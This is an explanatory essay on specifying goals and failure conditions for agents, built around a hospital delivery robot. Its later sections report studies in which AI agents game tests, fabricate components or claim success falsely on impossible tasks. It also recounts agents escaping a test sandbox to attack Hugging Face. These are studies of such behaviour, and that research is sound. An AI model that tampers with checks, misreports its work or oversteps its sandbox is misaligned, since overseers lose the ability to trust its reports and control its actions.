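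Single-minded commitment resembles a persistent goal, but the two can differ when the robot is unsure whether it can succeed. Suppose it has called the busy lift for an hour without success. With a persistent goal, it may stop only if it believes that the lift will never come, and no amount of waiting can establish that. A single-minded robot may stop as soon as it no longer believes that the lift can come, even if it hasn't concluded that the lift can't.

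Persistence alone doesn't ensure success. Cohen and Levesque derived a success result roughly as follows:

1. An agent does not keep any goal for ever.
2. It drops a persistent goal P only if it believes that P is true or that P will never be true.
3. Suppose it never comes to believe that P is impossible, and it is right whenever it believes P.
4. Then it must at some point believe P, and P is true.

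Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, objects that this kind of argument leaves out whether the agent knows how to achieve P or acts on its intention. The objection is convincing. A robot that sits in the pharmacy wanting to deliver must eventually stop wanting to, but that doesn't make it succeed. The assumption in step 1 only excludes the case in which the robot wants to deliver forever and fails.

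Singh proves success from four conditions instead. The agent must:

- intend to achieve P;
- keep the intention long enough;
- know how to achieve P;
- act on its intention and know-how, by taking an action that is sure to keep it on course whenever there is one.

In Singh's definition, an agent knows how to achieve P if it knows that P already holds, or if it knows of an action after which it will know how to achieve P, whatever else happens. Somebody who can dial every combination on a safe is able to open it, but doesn't know how to in this sense without knowing which combination to dial. The robot knows how to make the delivery from the main lobby, provided it knows which lift is the new one. It doesn't know how to from the pharmacy or the side lobby, however committed it is. Singh's theorem therefore guarantees delivery only from places where a winning strategy exists, and the best attempt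 matters most in the other places.

A robot that gives up also needs to know what to do next. Baral and Zhao give a formula for this, in which Q is a fallback such as "the pharmacy knows that the delivery has failed":

Aπ□((E◇P → Eπ◇P) ∧ (¬E◇P → Aπ◇Q))

The robot must leave itself a chance of delivering while delivery is possible, and must ensure the fallback once it is not. Fisher and colleagues verify a similar property for a satellite whose thrusters may fail beyond repair. The satellite eventually either believes from then on that it is on its path or has told ground control about the problem.

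### A limit on the cost of trying

The main objection to asking for the best attempt is that "best" has no meaning without a way to check effort and a limit on the resources the agent may use and the damage it may do. Under the definitions by Baral and Zhao and by Aminof and colleagues, the robot may not give up while any run still leads to the ward, no matter how many resources that run uses or how much damage it does. If the robot can force open a lift door and nothing else would work, its best attempt includes forcing the door. This problem is not limited to logic, since experimenters have also studied how real agents behave when they should give up.

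Prohibitions can exclude some of these attempts. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) compares only strategies that respect the preconditions of every action. The manager could make a technician's permission a precondition for forcing a door, and a robot without permission could then do its best without forcing it. But this precondition would not limit how much time or energy the robot spends on permitted actions.

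Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, add costs to the comparison. Their example is a robot arm that has to grasp a bin while a person nearby may keep moving it. Each of the robot's actions uses energy, and a strategy is better if it reaches the goal for less. Undominated strategies still exist, but they can be too optimistic. Suppose the hospital robot has three ways to the ward:

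| Route | Cost if people help | Cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Long ramp | 30 | 30 |
| Short ramp | 20 | 20 |
| Goods lift, if a porter holds the door | 5 | never arrives |

The short ramp dominates the long one, but it doesn't dominate the goods lift, because the lift costs less if a porter helps. A robot that risks taking the lift is therefore still "doing its best", even though it gives up a guaranteed delivery. This could not happen without costs, because a strategy that guarantees success would then dominate one that doesn't.

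Muvvala and colleagues therefore propose *admissible winning* strategies, which are undominated and guarantee success from every point where a guarantee is possible. In the example, only the short ramp qualifies. Such strategies always exist, but they may have to depend on past events as well as the current state.

The designer can also set an energy budget, which best effort lacked, and consider only strategies that can reach the goal within it if the environment cooperates. Every action, including waiting, uses energy, so this excludes the strategy in which the robot waits in the pharmacy for a month. Somebody still has to decide how much energy a delivery is worth.

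### Judging a failed attempt

Checking effort is harder than checking success because a good record doesn't prove that the policy is good. If the automatic doors happen to let the robot into the main lobby every day for a year, policies 1 and 4 produce identical records. These records don't show that policy 4 would give up in the side lobby, but an engineer who has the policy and a model of the building can find this out with the value test.

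Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests that an agent's behaviour may be correct even if it fails, provided the failure was reasonable given its information and resources. He builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that real decision-makers look for options that are good enough because they lack the time and knowledge to find the best one. Foster's agents have budgets that can cover money, time, computation and risk, and they have to decide how much of the budget to use on making decisions. An agent that has nearly used up its budget should simplify its approach or ask for more, instead of stopping abruptly.

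Asking for the best attempt suits recent agents built on large AI models better than the earlier methods do. The seven policies can be written in a table and checked before the robot moves, but Foster's agents work out what to do as they go, often with tools whose effects nobody has modelled, so there is no particular policy to check in advance. Asking for the best attempt is also fairer than requiring success, because a robot that picks the broken one of two identical-looking lifts has failed but had no reason to choose differently.

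However, Foster doesn't provide a test for "reasonable". He describes his account of agents as a conceptual decomposition, leaves open what it means formally to satisfy a goal, and lists the foundations of "good enough" correctness as future research. Two measures that he discusses show how much the choice of test matters:

- *Regret* is the difference between the agent's performance and that of an optimal policy with full information. If that policy would deliver 98 parcels out of 100 and the robot delivers 90, its regret is eight parcels. But the robot with two identical lifts may also have regret, even though it chose reasonably.
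- A *satisficing criterion* sets a threshold for acceptable results, given the agent's resources. The manager might accept any robot that delivers 90 parcels out of 100 within its energy budget. This is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the robot could have delivered the other ten.

Judging an agent by what it knew also rewards ignorance. If a robot never reads the notice about broken lifts, its choice of lift can always be called reasonable given what it knew. Foster counts the search for information among the things an agent spends resources on, so a judge could ask whether the robot should have read the notice, but then someone has to decide how much checking is enough. Foster also points out that a series of individually reasonable decisions can add up to a bad result, so approving each decision does not mean approving the whole attempt.

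For now, his proposal is more useful for investigating failures than for specifying goals. The manager can make part of it precise with a checklist: read the notices, try each working lift once, spend at most ten minutes, force nothing, and tell the pharmacy if the delivery fails. A log can show whether the robot did all this. But a robot that follows the checklist may still ignore an open lift the manager forgot to list, which a robot doing its best would have tried.

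## Asking for a probability of success, and choosing the numbers

A robot that does its best may deliver nine parcels in ten or one in a hundred, and the ward needs to know which. The manager can require that at least 97% of parcels reach the ward within two minutes of the order. Probabilistic versions of temporal logic write this as P≥0.97(◇[0,2] delivered). A policy satisfies this formula if its runs that deliver in time have a combined probability of at least 0.97. As with the goal of doing the robot's best, the manager must also set a limit on cost, in addition to the success rate and the deadline.

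### One attempt a minute

Suppose the robot makes one attempt a minute to get a parcel upstairs. On 98% of days the lift works, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9. On the other 2%, the lift is out of order all day and every attempt fails. When the lift works, the first k attempts all fail with probability 0.1ᵏ, so the robot delivers within k minutes with overall probability 0.98 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ).

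| Minutes allowed | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.979 |
| No limit, on the day of the order | 0.980 |

No same-day deadline gives a 99% probability of success, so a manager who demands 99% has written too strong a specification. A more persistent robot won't help, because the lift causes almost all the remaining failures.

Now suppose the lift never breaks down. The probability of delivery within k minutes is 1 − 0.1ᵏ, which approaches 1, so the robot eventually delivers with probability one. But "the robot delivers on every run" is false, because there is one run, with probability zero, on which every attempt fails. The robot still meets a requirement to deliver with probability one, without a separate fairness assumption to rule out this run.

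A single percentage also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. With a two-minute limit, about 3% of parcels fail, and two-thirds of these failures come on days when the lift is out of order and no parcel arrives at all. The ward may cope with an occasional late parcel but not with a whole day without deliveries. The manager can therefore require 99% within two minutes on days when the lift works, which is achievable, and give a separate instruction for the other days. This is safe only if the robot cannot break the lift, because the 99% requirement would then no longer apply.

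### Why the highest possible probability is too much to ask

The manager might ask for the highest probability that the building allows instead of choosing a number. In *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Soares explains the problem with this using a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Yudkowsky had used the cauldron earlier, in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, with a score of 1 if it is full and 0 if it is empty.

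This seemingly modest goal keeps the broom fetching water, even though a second cauldron of water earns nothing. The broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so it chooses the actions with the highest *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Even if that probability is 99.9%, the broom can use any spare resources to raise it a little further, since the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares calls such a goal open-ended. Mickey wanted the broom to be resourceful within limits and not to try too hard, but the score doesn't include those limits. It also leaves out other things he cares about, such as a dry floor.

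The hospital robot has the same problem. Its kth attempt adds 0.882 × 0.1ᵏ⁻¹ to the overall probability of delivery, which soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero. If the robot cannot tell whether the lift is broken, it should also become more pessimistic after each failure. After three failures, the probability that the lift is broken is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.95.

The next attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04. That probability is 0.75 after one failure, 0.30 after two and 0.004 after four. A robot whose only goal is to make delivery as likely as possible keeps trying all day, and it will force the lift door if that improves its chances at all. It might even bring a second parcel after a delivery, in case the nurse has dropped the first.

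Soares's argument assumes that the agent maximises an expected score and that its spare resources have no better use. A robot with ten other parcels to deliver would move on sooner, though it would still force a door if that were quick. Penalising the robot for the time it spends therefore solves only part of the problem.

Replacing the maximum with a threshold such as "at least 0.97" doesn't solve the problem either. The robot may stop once its plan is good enough, but it doesn't have to, and a policy that forces every door also meets the threshold. Soares adds that a modest overall goal may not be enough if some component of the system is maximising a goal of its own.

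### Aiming at a target value

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues propose agents that aim for a target, which they call an aspiration, instead of maximizing. The agent has to make the expected value of some quantity *equal* to the target. The quantity can be the number of apples in a household or the temperature of the planet. The target can also be a probability of success, if the quantity is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

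Suppose the lift is working, the robot has time for two attempts and its target is a 0.95 probability of delivery. The method then works as follows:

1. The robot computes the lowest and highest probabilities of delivery that any policy could achieve. At the start these are 0 (never try) and 0.99 (try twice). After one failure they are 0 and 0.9.
2. It does the same for each action. Trying now leads to a probability between 0.9, if it then gives up, and 0.99. Waiting for a minute leads to one between 0 and 0.9.
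3. The target of 0.95 is within the range for trying now, so the robot tries.
4. If the attempt fails, the robot carries the target forward by rescaling it. Since 0.95 is five-ninths of the way from 0.9 to 0.99, the new target is five-ninths of the way from 0 to 0.9, which is 0.5.
5. In the last minute, trying gives 0.9 and not trying gives 0. The robot therefore tries with probability 5/9, which gives 0.5.

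Its overall probability of delivery is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, as required.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the method hits a feasible target exactly if the agent's model of the world is correct and the task has finitely many states and no loops. A target is feasible if it lies between the lowest and highest values at the start, so the robot could not aim at 0.995 with two attempts. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step, the random choice between actions averages to the current target, and the rescaled targets for the possible outcomes average to the target for the chosen action.

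The agent could get the same guarantee much more simply by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then following either the highest-value policy or the lowest-value one. But if asked to restore the climate of 1800, it might then choose at random between an ice age and runaway heating. The step-by-step method can use moderate actions instead. Usually many policies achieve a given target and only a few achieve the maximum, so designers who set a target can choose the safest policy that achieves it.

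This is an attractive answer to the cauldron problem when too much is as bad as too little, but it suits parcel delivery less well. In the example, the robot sometimes refuses a second attempt that would have taken one minute, to avoid being too reliable. Heitzig and colleagues also allow a range of targets, which would remove this oddity. But the manager objects only to a robot that goes too far in trying to deliver, not to one that delivers too often, so for deliveries it makes more sense to limit the effort directly.

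### Measuring the agent against the best possible

A threshold can also be relative to what the environment allows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a bounded agent by two numbers, a failure rate δ between 0 and 1 and a maximum goal depth n. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

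P(success with its policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best policy).

The failure rate δ is therefore measured relative to the best achievable probability of success, and is not the proportion of tasks that the agent fails. For same-day delivery, the hospital robot's best possible probability is 0.98. With δ = 0.01, it has to achieve 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, which is exactly what it gets by making two attempts and then giving up. The best policy always meets a relative threshold, whereas no policy could meet the absolute threshold of 0.99.

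The disadvantage of a relative threshold is that the ward may receive very few parcels. If the lift worked on only one day in a hundred, a robot that delivered fewer than one parcel in a hundred could still meet the threshold. The manager also can't check whether the robot meets it without knowing the best possible probability of success.

The requirement is harder to meet when a task has more steps in sequence. Suppose the robot has to deliver ten parcels one after another on the same day. With up to two attempts for each, all ten arrive with probability 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.886, which is too low for δ = 0.01. With up to three attempts each, the probability is 0.98 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.970, which is just enough. Raising the two-attempt success rate for one parcel, 0.970, to the tenth power would give 0.74, which is wrong because all ten deliveries depend on the same lift.

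Richens and colleagues use their definition to prove that a capable agent must have learned a model of its environment. An engineer can use the choices of an agent that meets the bound to recover the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For p = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.043 both for an agent with δ = 0.01 and n = 101 and for one with δ = 0.5 and n = 201. An agent that often fails at long tasks may therefore have to know as much about the building as one that rarely fails at shorter tasks. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, so it doesn't cover a building with a cellar that the agent can't leave.

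Their own example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, reporting is the better choice. This goal includes a fallback but treats both outcomes as equally good. If the hospital manager wrote "deliver the parcel or tell the pharmacy that delivery has failed", the delivery robot could succeed every time by telephoning the pharmacy as soon as an order came in. Baral and Zhao's formula avoids this by requiring the fallback only once delivery is impossible.

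### How a stricter threshold shortens the tasks

Measurements of AI models show a similar trade-off between reliability and difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate this, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from task length. The estimate is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter horizon.

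tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% cut the length of the tasks by more than a factor of five. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, these two points imply a horizon of about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The hospital manager has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and would need 299 deliveries in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot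 delivers more than 99% of parcels on working days.

These figures are the times that humans need for the tasks, not deadlines for the agent. An agent usually takes a fraction of the human time on the tasks it completes, so giving GPT-5 a task and a 25-minute limit doesn't produce an 80% success rate. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every task of that length. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results, just as it helps the robot after a failed attempt but not when the lift is broken.

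Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% chance of success, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR could not find a clear upper limit because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal is summarising other press coverage, and notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

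Ordinary work gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Faisal reports his estimates for an 80% success rate as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

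In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin warns against reading too much even into METR's 80% figures, because a computer scores the tasks and very few of them penalize mistakes. But if a robot drops a hospital parcel, the parcel may be impossible to replace. Someone who wants to demand 80% success from an agent should therefore measure its success rate on the work in question, and accept that the tasks may have to be far shorter than METR's headline time horizon.

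### Correcting goals that are too ideal

Requirements engineers, who establish what a system must do before others build it, have long had to deal with goals that no system could meet. In 2000, Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed a method for this called obstacle analysis. An obstacle is a condition that can occur and would make the goal fail. The engineer negates the goal ("the parcel doesn't arrive within three minutes") and asks what could cause that, such as a broken lift, a crowded corridor or a flat battery. The engineer then looks for the causes of these, until each obstacle is specific enough to deal with.

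The hospital can deal with an obstacle by preventing it, giving the task to somebody it doesn't affect, reducing its consequences or weakening the goal. Prevention could make the manager's original demand for 99% achievable without any change to the robot. Better maintenance would have to cut lift failures from 2% of days to 0.9%, so that the robot could deliver within three minutes with probability 0.991 × 0.999 ≈ 0.990.

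In 2004, Letier and van Lamsweerde extended the approach to goals that a system satisfies only partly. They attach a measurable quantity to each goal, such as the proportion of emergency calls that an ambulance reaches within 14 minutes, and calculate that quantity from those of the subgoals. This is better than an unexplained score of 7 out of 10, because people can check the proportion against records. The formula 0.98 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ) is a calculation of this kind, with one factor for the lift and one for the robot's attempts.

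RELAX, a requirements language that Jon Whittle and colleagues presented in 2009, weakens goals in another way. It is meant for systems that adapt to conditions their designers could not foresee. The engineer decides which requirements must always hold and which can be relaxed temporarily, then rewrites the second group with phrases such as "as early as possible" or "as close as possible to". RELAX defines these phrases in fuzzy logic, where a requirement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

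This degree of satisfaction is easy to confuse with a probability. A robot that is slightly late every time might satisfy "as early as possible" to degree 0.9 on each delivery, while one that succeeds with probability 0.9 meets the deadline for nine parcels in ten on average. The first robot is better for delivering linen, but it may be useless for delivering blood if even a slight delay is too long.

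### Choosing the numbers for the robot

Suppose the ward needs a particular medicine within five minutes of ordering it, and a nurse can fetch it by the stairs in two. The manager can choose the numbers in this order:

1. Set the deadline by working back from the need. The nurse has to leave by minute three to be back by minute five, so the robot gets three minutes. If an engineer has computed the smallest limit that any robot could guarantee, the manager can see at once whether a guarantee is possible.
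2. Calculate the best achievable probability by that deadline. Here it is 0.979. To demand more, the manager has to remove an obstacle first.
3. Set the threshold lower, to allow for errors in the estimates. If attempts really succeed with probability 0.8 and the lift fails on 3% of days, the robot achieves 0.97 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 0.962. A threshold of 96% survives both errors.
4. Limit the effort. Suppose a delivery is worth 20 minutes of the robot's time. Each attempt takes one minute, so it is worthwhile only if it succeeds with probability above 1/20. After two failures the probability is 0.30, and after three it is 0.04, so the robot should stop after three. Theories of intention that let an agent stop only once it believes success impossible would keep it trying. The manager also forbids forcing doors, whatever the probability.
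5. Say what happens on failure. After the third failed attempt, the robot immediately tells the nurse to use the stairs, which will happen for about 2% of orders. Since the lift is then very probably broken, the pharmacy sends no more parcels by robot until a technician has checked it.
6. Decide how to check the numbers. A month without a single lift failure has a probability of 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a good month says little about the 2%. The manager should estimate that figure from several years of lift records, and can estimate the success rate of attempts from a few weeks of deliveries.

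The manager should also apply the 96% to each ward separately. If it applied only to the average over all orders, the robot could ignore a ward that places one order in a hundred and still deliver 0.99 × 0.979 ≈ 97% of parcels on time.

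## What agents do when the goal cannot be met

The robot sends the nurse to the stairs after three failed attempts because the manager wrote that into its instructions. Suppose instead that the manager wrote only "every parcel reaches the ward" and the lift has broken down permanently. No policy can then satisfy the specification, but the robot will still do something. It may report that it failed, which is harmless. It may also drive back and forth until its battery is empty, report a delivery that never happened, or force the lift door.

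Language model agents usually start work without anyone checking whether their goal is achievable, so researchers have begun giving them impossible goals to see what they do.

Tasks with no legitimate solution make successful cheating unusually easy to detect, because an agent can pass only by breaking a rule or defeating the purpose of the task. If the pharmacy locks the only lift and the robot's log then shows a delivery, something is wrong, whatever else the log contains. When an agent passes an ordinary test, somebody has to read the record of its actions to find out whether it did the work or found a shortcut. However, counting passes on impossible tasks misses agents that try to cheat and fail, and the count is only as reliable as the claim that the task is impossible.

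### Programming tasks with contradictory tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made two existing sets of programming tasks impossible. One consists of 103 short, self-contained problems, and the other of 349 repairs to real software projects with many files. Each task comes with a written description and unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check a program's output. Zhong and colleagues had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the description, in one of two ways:

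- In a *one-off* task, a single expected answer is wrong. A function that should return 4 has to return 5.
- In a *conflicting* task, the wrong test stands next to the correct one, so the same function call has to return both 4 and 5.

For the repairs, they discarded any task that an agent could pass with the known correct solution or by changing nothing. The agents could read and edit the tests and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were faulty, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

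OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs but only 2.9% of the short one-off problems. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% of the repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result.

More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The agents also cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may have to understand a complicated project to cheat on it, so a high cheating rate may partly reflect skill at cheating rather than a greater willingness to try. All the models date from 2025 and have successors, so the absolute rates matter less than how they changed with the conditions.

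The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems and a small one on the repairs. An option to stop made a large difference on the repairs too, at least for OpenAI's models. The figures below are for conflicting tasks:

| Tasks | Model | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | Loose to strict instructions | 92% | 1% |
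| Short problems | o3 (OpenAI) | Loose to strict instructions | over 85% | 33% |
| Repairs | GPT-5 | Loose to strict instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | Loose to strict instructions | 55% | 50% |
| Repairs | GPT-5 | Option to stop added | 54% | 9% |
| Repairs | o3 | Option to stop added | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, two demands that contradicted each other. Another version dropped the demand to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the short problems. The strict version reduced cheating by telling the agent to stop if it found a faulty test and not to adapt its code to pass it.

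But agents in the main experiment couldn't stop, because they had to complete a fixed number of turns. After each failed submission, they were told again which tests had failed. The option to stop let an agent end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's rate of 54% is therefore partly due to its being told to stop without being given a way to do so. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised honest success on the original repairs from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

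Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered their performance on the original tasks. A few agents passed impossible tasks even without seeing the tests. Zhong and colleagues think that most of these agents had written code flexible enough to accept unexpected cases, so counting every pass as cheating is slightly too strict when the tests are hidden.

### A component nobody can obtain

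Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studies a more ordinary obstacle, a missing software component. The study is a small student project at Uppsala University, but unlike ImpossibleBench, it tests giving agents a way to report problems without also giving them a rule against cheating. The agents prepare a computer to run a piece of software by installing every component the software needs until its tests run. Matter built four test projects that each needed a component the agent could not legitimately get, for instance because it was on a company server that outsiders cannot reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake component or changed the tests.

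The agent, using the existing tool SetupX and Alibaba's model Qwen3.5-Plus, faked the component in all 16 runs when no rule forbade it. Matter then added a rule to the prompt, the instructions that the model receives. The rule forbade the agent to write its own replacement and defined the correct outcome as reporting that the setup was impossible. The agent still faked the component in 15 of 24 runs. In a later comparison with the rule in the prompt, it did so in 12 of 12, so the true rate may well be higher than 15 in 24. Putting the rule in the project's documentation had little effect. The agent faked the component in 21 of 24 runs, partly because in many runs it never opened the file.

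Some agents mentioned the rule before breaking it. One wrote that it was not allowed to replace the component, then called doing so "the expected environment setup" and created the fake. Matter rightly warns that what an agent writes before acting may not be its reason for acting. The two existing tools in the study, SetupX and Repo2Run, usually marked the faked setups as successful, so a user would have been told that the setup had worked when it had not.

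To see what would help, Matter wrote a simple agent and gave it different combinations of rules and ways out. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in cheating for Qwen3.5-Plus and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Added to the agent's instructions and tools | Qwen | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
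| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with an explicit ban on fake components | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with the ban, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A ban in the prompt, with an instruction to stop | 3 | 0 |
| The ban in the prompt, the reporting tool, and an automatic end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

Without an explicit ban on cheating, neither model ever used the reporting tool. The ban and the tool together cut Qwen's cheating from 16 runs to 2. With the ban alone, Qwen cheated in only 3 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the limit of 60 steps, so the ban mostly replaced fakes with wasted effort. When Qwen could also end the run by reporting the problem, it reported failure in 15 runs and reached the limit in one.

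The agent did not cheat in any of the 16 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. Matter did not test the prompt and the reporting tool without the automatic ending, so we don't know how much the ending contributed. The agent had no warning that a report would end the run, so the ending can only have stopped it from carrying on afterwards. The ways out didn't make the agents give up on a solvable project. They set it up correctly in all eight runs of every condition and never reported a problem with it.

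Adding the most effective combination to the existing tools was harder. Again out of 16 runs, all with Qwen, the tests passed in:

| Version of the tool | Repo2Run | SetupX |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 15 |
| Ban added, with reporting as one more text command | 16 | 7 |
| Ban added, with every action as a built-in tool call | 13 | 0 |
| The same, with a new prompt and no reminders | 0 | not tested |

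A built-in tool call is a structured request that the model's interface handles separately from ordinary text. SetupX needed only the switch to built-in tool calls. After every step, Repo2Run also reminded the agent to make the tests pass, and the agent stopped cheating only after Matter removed the reminder and replaced the prompt with one that put less weight on passing. Because Matter made both changes together, either may have stopped the cheating.

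In an earlier experiment, Matter asked agents either to make the tests pass or to report whether they passed. With no ban on faking the component and no way to report a problem, the agents faked it in all 24 impossible runs under each wording. Softening the demand had no visible effect there, whereas in Repo2Run less pressure to pass apparently helped once the agent had a clear rule and a way to report. A hospital manager who wants honest reports of failure should therefore forbid the likely shortcuts by name, make reporting as easy as any other action, and not keep reminding the robot to deliver.

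Matter also summarises an experiment by Francesca Gomez (2026) on a larger group of eight models, which cheated in 23.6% of runs without any countermeasure. A channel for reporting problems reduced this to 15.0%, a written policy to 9.7% and both together to 5.3%, with no detectable loss of completed tasks. The channel helped even without a policy in Gomez's experiment but not in Matter's, perhaps because the tasks or the models differed.

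### Carrying on when success is impossible

A way to stop is useful only if the agent recognises that it should stop. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise this in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, using agents that complete tasks by calling a fixed set of tools, such as one for making payments. They had three strong models solve the tasks, then removed every tool that all the successful runs had used. In the hospital, this would mean locking the lift because every successful delivery had used it.

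The method can wrongly label a task infeasible if there is another route that none of the models took. People therefore checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and judged over 94% of those they checked to be infeasible. Each agent had instructions to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to answer with a stop signal if a necessary tool was missing. These conditions were favourable because the agents knew they could stop and when they should.

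Even so, the nine models in the study carried on with between 23.5% and 73.9% of the infeasible tasks on average. Five of them illustrate how little this had to do with success on the original tasks:

| Model | Original tasks completed | Infeasible tasks continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
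| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model, but carried on with more than twice as many infeasible ones as GPT-5.5 did. The models did worst on long customer-service conversations, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1% of infeasible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is harder to notice when a task takes many dependent steps.

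Carrying on with an infeasible task uses tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that users usually pay for. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, where the payment tool is missing, stopping early uses less than a tenth as many tokens as trying and failing. If that ratio held generally, an agent that carried on with 23.5% of infeasible tasks would use about 3.1 times as many tokens on them as one that always stopped at once, and an agent that carried on with 73.9% would use about 7.7 times as many. The ratio comes from a single example, so these multiples show only the likely scale of the waste.

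Cheng and colleagues report that having one agent plan and another carry out the plan reduced the average rate of carrying on with infeasible tasks from 54.6% to 17.5%. The comparison may cover only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the starting figure matches that model's average, while the nine models together average about 49%. Letting models reason at length before answering also helped them notice infeasible tasks, and it saved tokens overall because they stopped sooner.

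Tests should measure more than how often agents carry on with impossible tasks, because an agent that always stopped would get a perfect score of zero. Agents do sometimes stop too early on tasks they could finish. Cheng and colleagues also found that some models gave correct answers without the tools they needed, probably because they had seen the test data in training. The models broke no rule by answering, so an impossible task is a reliable test only if the agent can't already know the answer.

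Some theories of commitment let an agent drop a goal once it believes success is impossible. These results show a gap in those theories, because many current agents don't form that belief in time, even when someone has just asked them to check.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, impossible tasks contributed to damage outside the test. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents got out of it and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a separate account for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based on six days of work at OpenAI.

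The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness and no other. For some programs, this is impossible. Its creators did not intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Some of these may just be very hard, so neither figure identifies exactly which tasks are impossible.

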